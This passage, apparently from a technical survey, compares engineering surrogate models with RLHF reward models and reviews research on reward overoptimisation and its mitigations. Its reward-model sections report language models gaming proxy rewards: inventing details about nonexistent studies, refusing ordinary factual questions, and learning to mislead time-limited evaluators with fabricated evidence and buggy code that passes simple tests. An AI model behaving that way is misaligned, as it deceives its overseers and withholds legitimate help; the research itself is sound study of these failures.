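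Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions in the crystal. The calculations had given each element its own positions, so an ordered version of a known compound counted as new.

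Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that its aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully than the automated system had. His reply is a better defence of the robotics than of the claim of 41 new compounds.

The dispute is almost no evidence about graph networks, although people often mention it together with GNoME, because the alleged errors were in the simulator's assumptions and in the analysis of the experiments. A surrogate that copied the simulator perfectly would have led to the same targets. Rerunning a crystal in the simulator would not have revealed the problem, because the rerun would have used the same assumption about where the atoms go.

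### Why average error misranks crystal models

*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for choosing a surrogate for such a search. Most of the models compared were graph networks. The models were trained on the Materials Project and then predicted the stability of roughly 257,000 other crystals, many of them chemically unlike the training data.

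The study found that a model with a low average error can still label many unstable crystals as stable. This happens when many candidates are close to the limit of stability, where a small error is enough to change the label.

Suppose two out of ten crystals are stable, with energies 20 meV below the stability limit, and the other eight are 20 meV above it. One model predicts every energy 25 meV too low, so it labels all ten as stable, and eight of the ten follow-up calculations are wasted on unstable crystals. Another model is off by 100 meV each time, but its predictions are too low for the stable crystals and too high for the unstable ones, so it labels all ten correctly even though its average error is four times as large.

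Real models' errors are less neat than the ones in this example, but it shows why Riebesell and colleagues also count how many of the selected crystals are actually stable. Ma and Zhao similarly found that R² was a poor guide to the quality of a surrogate's choices.

The best models in the benchmark predicted the forces on the atoms as well as the energy, and moved the atoms until the predicted energy stopped falling. This is an optimisation on a surrogate, but it still improved the results. It usually stops at the nearest low point in the predicted energy, so the atoms don't move far from where they started. A search that can freely change the elements and their arrangement has many more ways to reach a bad prediction.

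### What separates the successes from the failures

Each of these engineering searches used a surrogate to choose designs:

| Surrogate | Task | Optimiser | Prediction and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, step by step | Water landscape | Gradient | Close match |
| ResNet-18, reward only | Water landscape | Gradient | Reward of 1.12 predicted, 0.40 in rerun |
| Diffusion transformer | Airfoil at three speeds | Evolutionary | Average gap of 2.92 drag counts |
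| Diffusion transformer | Mars airfoil | Evolutionary | Four of six searches gave acceptable designs |
| NeuralFoil | Airfoil, one condition | Four methods, then gradient | Ratio of about 360 predicted, 327 in rerun |
| NeuralFoil | Airfoil, six conditions | Five methods | Drag within 2.67 per cent |
| Transolver | Estate car | Four methods | Drag of 0.065 predicted, no rerun |
| CANTO | Simplified car | Gradient | Drag within 2.2 per cent |

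The results seem to depend on whether the new designs require the surrogate to predict something unlike what it learned. Water meets a sloping surface in much the same way on a new landscape as on an old one, but a car with 13 features at their limits may have a pattern of airflow that appears nowhere in the training data. The number of design variables does not explain the results, because the graph network handled 625 heights while the Transolver failed with 20 features of a car.

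How accurate a surrogate needs to be also depends on the objective. The score for the water tasks depended on the particles' final positions, and it changed only slightly if a few of them were wrong. Drag, by contrast, is the small difference between large forces, and dividing lift by drag adds another source of error. A surrogate that is accurate enough to steer water might be far too inaccurate to design a wing. The airfoil search by Allen and colleagues shows that a graph network can do both, though it had many similar airfoils to learn from.

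The people running the tests may also have influenced the results. Allen et al. and Leibovici et al. developed the methods that performed well in their studies. Lei et al. were proposing a correction for surrogates, so they had a reason to look for tasks where a surrogate alone would fail. The ShapeBench team did not develop NeuralFoil, BlendedNet or the Transolver for cars, and its benchmark includes tools for detecting exploitation. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the successes and failures are not a random sample of design problems.

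Few of these studies measured regret, because that requires a good search in the simulator as well as a rerun of the chosen design. The graph-network airfoil and transonic airfoil studies are the clearest exceptions. None of these tests combined a graph network, many free variables and a simulator rerun of the result in a search over a full three-dimensional car or aircraft. It is also unclear how the graph network would have performed on the water tasks against an optimiser designed to look for its errors.

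The landscape task is the simplest one for separating the effects of architecture and of learning the dynamics. Researchers could train a graph network on the same 1,000 landscapes to predict only the reward, then compare the designs optimised with it to those optimised with the ResNet. They could also train an image network to predict the motion of the water. If the graph network failed and the image network succeeded, the advantage would come from step-by-step prediction and not from the graph.

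## Reward models as surrogates for human judgement

People usually judge the quality of a summary by reading it, because no program can compute it as a simulator computes the drag of a wing. Training a language model can require scores for hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model is the surrogate, and human judgement takes the place of the simulator. The optimiser is any procedure that pushes the language model towards answers with higher scores. The reward models in these studies are transformers, not graph neural networks. Each predicts only a score, like the ResNet whose predictions were too high for the water landscapes designed with it.

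### Training on pairs of answers

Labellers usually compare two answers instead of giving each one a mark. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model started as a language model that could already write summaries. They added a final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), as the score of summary y for post x. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a labeller prefers the first summary:

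P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

If two summaries have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises that probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 per cent. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the preferred summary 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

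The reward model had errors that an optimiser could exploit. To test it, labellers made small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. Training a language model on these scores would therefore somewhat reward longer summaries, whether or not they were better.

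*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general requests. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, and then to rank the model's own answers. They trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the resulting models were called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which shows that optimising against a surrogate can work very well, at least up to a point.

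### How far the language model has moved

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and training changes those probabilities. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) is its probability afterwards, then

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers. The unit is the nat. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. Suppose a model opens 10 per cent of its answers with a compliment and training changes only that share. Raising it to 50 per cent gives a divergence of 0.51, and raising it to 100 per cent gives 2.30.

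The simplest optimiser is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model itself unchanged, but the selected answers follow a different distribution. To compute the divergence, rank all possible answers by score and let u be the share of answers that score lower, so that u runs evenly from 0 to 1. The best of n answers lands near u with a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

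KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, the formula gives about 5.9. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two possible answers, each with a probability of one half. However large n is, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n answers are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long answers.

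Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. The usual objective is the reward model's score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL measures how far the model has diverged from its starting point and β sets the penalty's strength. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model's answers varied and to keep them similar to those in the reward model's training data.

### A reward model in place of people

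Stiennon and colleagues also trained several language models against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but weaker penalties allowed more optimisation, which made the summaries worse. Eventually, people liked them less as their predicted scores rose.

Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,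 and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the divergence. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to n = 60,000.

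The best-of-n formula is a parabola. Its slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at

d = a/(2b).

The gold score there is a²/(4b). Beyond that point, every further increase in d makes the chosen answers worse, and at d = a/b they are no better than the model's ordinary answers. For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | Divergence | d | Gold score |
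|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The decline past the peak is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only 5 per cent of the gain. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1).

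Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. Some changes to a language model add divergence without affecting quality. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisers, though it gives smooth curves for each one. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

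### Larger proxies, more data and the penalty

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every proxy, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small and large proxies therefore gave similar initial gains, but the large ones could withstand more optimisation.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once did not raise it. The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, but the evidence for this was weak.

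Using a larger language model made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and neither model was very capable by current standards.

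At any given divergence, training with the divergence penalty produced a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, because it made the model stop diverging sooner. This can still prevent harm if the model stops near the peak gold score, but someone has to choose β, and the proxy score doesn't show where that peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend heavily on their training settings.

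Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on newer open models. The language models and proxies came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and had 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold score was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. With a standard penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The proxy score kept rising, and by the end 41 to 66 per cent of its gain had no matching gain in the gold score.

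Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. In one exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. This is weak evidence, since some of the main runs had drops at least as large.

The behaviour behind these averages was less reassuring, and the proxies' accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal it. The Qwen and Llama proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons and were both 79.8 per cent accurate on those pairs. Language models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 to 95 per cent before this training. Those trained against the Llama proxy learned to avoid answering. They left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent,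 typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

### Why noise alone cannot explain the decline

Independent normal noise makes a surrogate overestimate its top choices, but it can't make their true value fall as the predictions rise. Among the 1,000 wings, a higher prediction still meant a better wing on average, and the same holds for a reward model with errors of this kind. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, the gold score fell while the proxy score was still rising, so the proxy's errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the answers.

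Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation moves the answers outside the proxy's training distribution. They link this extremal effect to b, and the steady overestimation caused by noise to a. This interpretation fits their finding that b falls as proxies get larger, but they did not separate the two effects directly.

Heavy-tailed errors could cause a different failure, one that a divergence penalty would not prevent. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the rewards of a model's ordinary answers are heavy-tailed, another model can have an enormous average reward with almost no divergence from the first. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead gives answers that score above a million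 once in 100,000 times, it still gains at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.00015. Almost all of its answers stay the same, so their true quality hardly changes.

This strategy is impractical when rewards are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is 1, giving answers that score above 1,000 just 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues also extended their reassuring result for independent, light-tailed errors from selection thresholds to penalties. With such errors, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

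They searched for answers that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score extremely highly, changing the text piece by piece to raise the score. Using the highest-scoring answer they found for 1 per cent of answers would take a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.026. That is reassuring about this particular failure, but the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that a reward model can mislead an optimiser without such extreme errors.

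### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected answer. The language model then contains an implied reward,

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

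and training fits this quantity to the comparisons much as it would fit a separate reward model.

Overoptimisation persisted without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. They used language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, with GPT-4 judging the results in place of people. Quality generally rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a weak constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model trained with IPO, however, showed little or no decline.

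The formula d(a − b·ln d) fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The two shapes that had seemed to distinguish reinforcement learning from best-of-n selection are therefore hard to tell apart here, and the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure using an example with three possible answers. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. A model that always answers C fits these comparisons as well as one that gives A and B half the time each. Real data contain many more comparisons but still cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. In a small artificial problem, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences absent from the data. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied reward on comparisons had little or no relation to the quality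 of the summaries.

### How data limit the useful amount of optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not fit a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget (the most divergence the optimiser may use), the attainable gain grows in proportion to

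√min(log M, K).

They derived the law from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over the starting model is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part of the bound holds because a shift of divergence K from a normal distribution can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other answer. No method can do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues proved that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve gains within a constant factor of this bound, even with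 noisy labels.

Extra data therefore raises the maximum gain very little. If p is 0.01, the gain is at most 4.17σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.69σ with 3 million, so ten times as much labelling raises the limit by 12 per cent.

Under the law, K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one exceeds what the data can support and risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, K can increase by ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n selection, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers. But the law doesn't give a starting value for K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. It also describes the best result that any method could achieve. That result levels off as K grows, whereas the gold score of an actual proxy can fall.

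To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a language model wrote 8,192 answers. The researchers applied best-of-n selection for many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. They also reweighted the answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, without training a language model.

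A straight line in √(log M) fitted the peak scores with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three sizes of proxy. When they added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, R² was still about 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest proxy without label noise, the alternatives compared as follows:

| Peak gold score as a linear function of | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
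| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but it barely supports the square root for the smallest proxy, where log M fits almost as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. M rises 500-fold, but √(log M) rises by only about 40 per cent, and over such a narrow range a straight line and a gentle curve are hard to tell apart. The square root has a clearer advantage for the larger proxies without label noise.

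Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts also grew with M, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider variety of prompts. The fits test how the peak depends on M, but they don't test whether the recommended rule for K works in practice. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual language-model training to future work.

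### How human judgement differs from a simulator

Unlike a human judge, the 6-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter gold models can be run on any answer and give the same score every time, much as an engineer can rerun a simulation of a chosen wing and get the same drag. Human judgement usually takes longer to obtain. XFOIL evaluates an airfoil in half a second, while the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected took thousands of hours of labellers' time. A delta-wing simulation also takes a lot of computation, but engineers do not need a second simulator to confirm the result, whereas labellers may disagree about the same answer.

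People often disagree when they compare texts. In the summary study, carefully trained labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on summaries. Labellers picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement would have been 25 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues say that the earlier project produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers did not.

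Asking more people reduces random mistakes, but people also disagree because they have different preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Averaging their judgements gives a stable number that may describe neither user's preference. A surrogate that predicts a wing's drag doesn't have this problem, because the drag doesn't depend on who runs the simulator.

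A more serious problem is that optimisation can make people worse judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the score used in training. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check each answer or ten to check each program. The researchers used untimed expert readers to establish which answers were correct, and extensive software tests to establish which programs were.

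RLHF raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. With a reward model trained specifically for the question-answering task, evaluators approved 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent before RLHF. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and make consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs more often passed the evaluators' simple tests while still containing errors. The obvious cause of the programming result is that the training reward checked only the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

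The people in this study had little time, and experts with several hours would presumably have caught many of the errors. But if a reward model has learned people's own weaknesses, the answers that exploit it may also fool the next person who checks them, whereas rerunning a simulator normally reveals when a surrogate has wrongly predicted low drag. Simulators can have a similar problem, as in the A-Lab dispute, where a new calculation would have repeated the same mistaken assumption about the atoms. A physical experiment can settle such a case, but there may be no equally clear test for a long argument or a complicated program.

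Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this gap between people's labels and what people want. Their gold model is fixed and gives consistent answers, so in this respect it is closer to a simulator than to a person. The rise and fall in their curves should therefore carry over to engineering at least as well as to human feedback. The same goes for the lessons that a surrogate's own score can't show when to stop optimising, and that accuracy on held-out examples is a poor guide to accuracy on the examples an optimiser will choose.

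The formulas are harder to transfer because KL divergence needs a starting distribution, and a gradient search for a better wing usually has only a starting design. An engineer could still draw the equivalent curve for a graph neural network by saving designs throughout a search, running each one in the simulator, and plotting its true drag against its distance from the training data.

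## Keeping the optimiser where the surrogate can be trusted

Engineers can make surrogate exploitation less likely without running the simulator again. They can penalise uncertain predictions, forbid designs that are too unlike the training data, or train the surrogate to predict low values for unfamiliar designs. All of these safeguards need a way to recognise a bad prediction without knowing the true value, and they fail when it is wrong.

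### Penalising disagreement

If the members of an ensemble make very different predictions for the same design, most of them must be wrong. The usual safeguard subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average:

score(x) = m(x) − k·s(x).

Here m is the mean of the members' predictions, s is their standard deviation (the "spread"), and k sets how cautious the search is. Allen and colleagues only averaged the members of their graph-network ensemble for airfoils, which amounts to k = 0. Using the lowest prediction of any member instead avoids having to choose k.

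The following invented predictions, from an ensemble of five, show what these rules can and can't do. Higher values are better.

| Wing | Five predictions | Mean | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Lowest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 3.2 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
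| D | 3.0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.10 | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

One member badly overestimates wing B, so B ranks above A on the mean. A ranks above B under either penalty (k = 1 or k = 2) and under the lowest-prediction rule. Wing C is a real improvement, but it is unlike the training data and the members' predictions for it differ. It ranks above A when k = 1, but below A when k = 2 or under the lowest-prediction rule. All five members have the same error on wing D, so it ranks first under every rule even though it is the worst of the four.

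Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules on language models. They used ensembles of five smaller reward models to repeat the experiment in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Their penalty subtracted the variance, the square of the spread.

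With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither the variance penalty nor the lowest-score rule led to any overoptimisation. The final gold scores were about 30 per cent higher than with single reward models, and about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. Plain averaging also helped, but it still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Both cautious rules reduced the decline in the gold score, but Coste and colleagues had to add a small divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it entirely. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final answers clearly worse. The ensemble therefore let the language model change more before its answers got worse.

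An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and query as one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that needs less computation, in which one network has three output layers that each predict a score. It performed about as well as three separate reward models, and both did better than a single one. But the three outputs share almost all of their weights, so a mistake in the shared part can affect all of them.

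### Errors that every member shares

Write the prediction of member i as

f̂ᵢ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + eᵢ(x),

where b is the error that all the members share and eᵢ is the part that differs between them. Averaging more members shrinks the eᵢ part and leaves b unchanged. The spread measures only the eᵢ part, so the penalty has no effect on b. For wing D, b is 2.6 and the spread is 0.06.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for ensembles of reward models. If the members' errors average out, optimising against a larger ensemble gives a language model closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the language model still converges as the ensemble grows, but to the one that the biased average would produce.

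Members share errors because they usually have the same training data and architecture. For the objective 2x − x² again, suppose an engineer fits five straight lines, each to its own 50 random simulator runs between x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 3 their predictions would have a spread of only about 0.1, but all five would be about 6 too high. A penalty would need a k of about 60 to cancel the error.

Graph neural networks can all make the same error if they use too few rounds of message passing. Five networks with five rounds each would all miss the effect of a wing's leading edge on its distant trailing edge, however much their weights differed. Varying the number of rounds, or combining graph networks with transformers, should make shared errors less common, but none of the studies described here has tested this against an optimiser.

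*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) gives direct evidence that the source of variation between ensemble members matters for reward models. It compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members came from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for the final training. In the other, each member started from a separately pretrained model. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. But language models still learned to exploit some errors, because all the members made similar ones.

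Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, yet they reported that it practically eliminated overoptimisation. This is compatible with the finding of Eisenstein and colleagues, who looked for particular bad habits in the answers, because a steady or rising average gold score can hide such habits. The gold model in the Coste experiment also labelled the training data, so any flaw in its preferences counted as correct.

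### Limits on distance

A design's distance from the training data can show that it is unfamiliar even when all the members of an ensemble make similar predictions for it. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2026) combined a distance limit with an ensemble of five ordinary neural networks. Its simulator, Tornado, is a fast program that treats the wing as a thin lifting surface and ignores the air's viscosity.

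They described each wing and flight condition with 12 features, such as span, sweep and speed, and rescaled the features so that distances in them were comparable. The rule bars any design whose average distance to its 20 nearest training designs is too large:

d₂₀(x) = (1/20) Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖ ≤ 1.381.

The sum runs over those 20 neighbours. In a separate set of 15,000 simulations, 95 per cent of the designs were within this limit.

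Fath Lipaei and colleagues used the same 15,000 separate simulations to correct the ensemble's uncertainty. The search used 14 predicted quantities, including lift, drag and the load at the root of the wing. The researchers widened the ensemble's 95 per cent ranges so that all 14 contained the true values in 95 per cent of those simulations. They then reran 20 chosen wings at three speeds each. The original ranges contained all 14 true values in only 10 of the 60 runs. Independent and perfectly calibrated ranges would do so 49 per cent of the time, so the ensemble's spread was far too small. The widened ranges contained all 14 values in 58 of the 60 runs.

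That correction is reliable only for designs like those in the separate set. On a test set of deliberately unusual designs, the wider ranges were all correct 74 per cent of the time. Varying the width with a design's distance from the data raised this to 91 per cent, but made the ranges 55 per cent wider on average.

The researchers checked 16,384 candidate wings against their requirements for lift, stability and load. The number that passed depended heavily on how cautious they were:

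| How the wings had to meet the requirements | Wings accepted |
|---|---|
| On the average prediction | 9,409 |
| Across the corrected 90 per cent range | 5,736 |
| Across the corrected 95 per cent range | 2,998 |
| The same, without the distance limit | 3,077 |

All 20 rerun wings met every requirement, which is good evidence that the accepted designs were safe. It is weak evidence for the distance limit, because the limit removed only 79 wings that had passed everything else. The candidates were also fixed in advance and spread evenly over the same range of shapes as the training data. An optimiser that followed the surrogate's gradient would have had more opportunity to find errors.

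The corrected ranges probably rejected many good wings. Fath Lipaei and colleagues required the whole range of predicted lift to be within 5 per cent of the glider's weight. When they reran 20 of the accepted wings, the lift of every one was within 2.4 per cent of the weight, so all 20 would have met a 3 per cent requirement. But if the method had required the whole predicted range to be within 3 per cent, it would have accepted only 40 of the 16,384 candidates. The researchers didn't rerun any rejected wings, so the number of good designs they lost is unknown.

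### Limits on confidence

Some surrogates also output a confidence score. NeuralFoil's runs from 0 to 1. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this score in designing a small glider's wing and flight path together. The optimiser could use a wing only if NeuralFoil's confidence in it was at least 0.6.

The flight conditions a glider meets depend on its path, which changes whenever the wing does. A glider that lands steeply, for example, meets different conditions from one that glides a long way. If the rule covered every possible condition, it would reject good wings because of conditions they never meet. Affinita and colleagues therefore recalculated the flight path after each change to the wing and applied the rule only to conditions close to that path.

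In a task where the glider had to land in a short distance, removing the limit reduced the predicted landing cost, which combines distance, sinking speed and pitch, from 192 to 160. Confidence fell from an average of 0.97 to almost zero. The new airfoil was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed its lower one, so nobody could build it. XFOIL failed at 92 per cent of the conditions near the flight path. Where it did run, the surrogate's median error was 13 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for the airfoil found with the limit.

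The limit still allowed large improvements. In a different task, maximising gliding distance, the average distance computed by XFOIL rose from 24 to 60 metres. The search started from standard airfoils not designed for this glider, so it could improve on them a lot without going far from familiar shapes.

A confidence limit can fail if the confidence score is too high for a bad design. In the ShapeBench search for the best lift-to-drag ratio, XFOIL's value was 9 per cent below the prediction despite such a limit. Most graph neural networks have no built-in confidence score. Affinita and colleagues suggest using ensemble disagreement, corrected ranges or the density of the training data instead, but these signals have their own weaknesses.

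### Training a surrogate to be cautious

Caution can also go into the surrogate's training. Ranking losses change the training too, but they don't specifically lower the predictions for unfamiliar designs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this by adding a penalty to the usual squared error. For an objective to maximise, the loss is

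L = ½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α(E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]).

E_D is an average over the training designs, whose true values are y. E_μ is an average over designs that the program finds by starting from training designs and following the surrogate's gradient uphill for 50 steps. The program repeats this search throughout training, as the surrogate changes. The penalty lowers the predictions for the designs it finds and raises those for the training designs, and α sets the penalty's strength.

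A short calculation shows what the penalty does. Let D(x) be how common a design is in the training data and μ(x) how common it is among the designs that the uphill search reaches. If the surrogate is flexible enough to take any value at any design, and μ stays fixed, the loss is smallest when

f̂(x) = f(x) − α(μ(x)/D(x) − 1).

With α = 0.1, the penalty lowers the prediction by 0.5 for a design six times as common in the uphill search as in the data, and raises it by 0.1 for a training design that the search never reaches. The size of the change doesn't depend on whether the original prediction was too high, so if the search leads to a wing that really is better, the penalty lowers the prediction for that wing too.

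The surrogate also has to be flexible enough to fit the data while predicting low values elsewhere. In the straight-line example, if the uphill search always ends at x = 3, the slope that minimises the loss is 1 − 30α. For any α below 1/30, the line slopes upwards and the optimiser still picks x = 3. At α = 1/30, the line is flat and the surrogate predicts the same value for every design.

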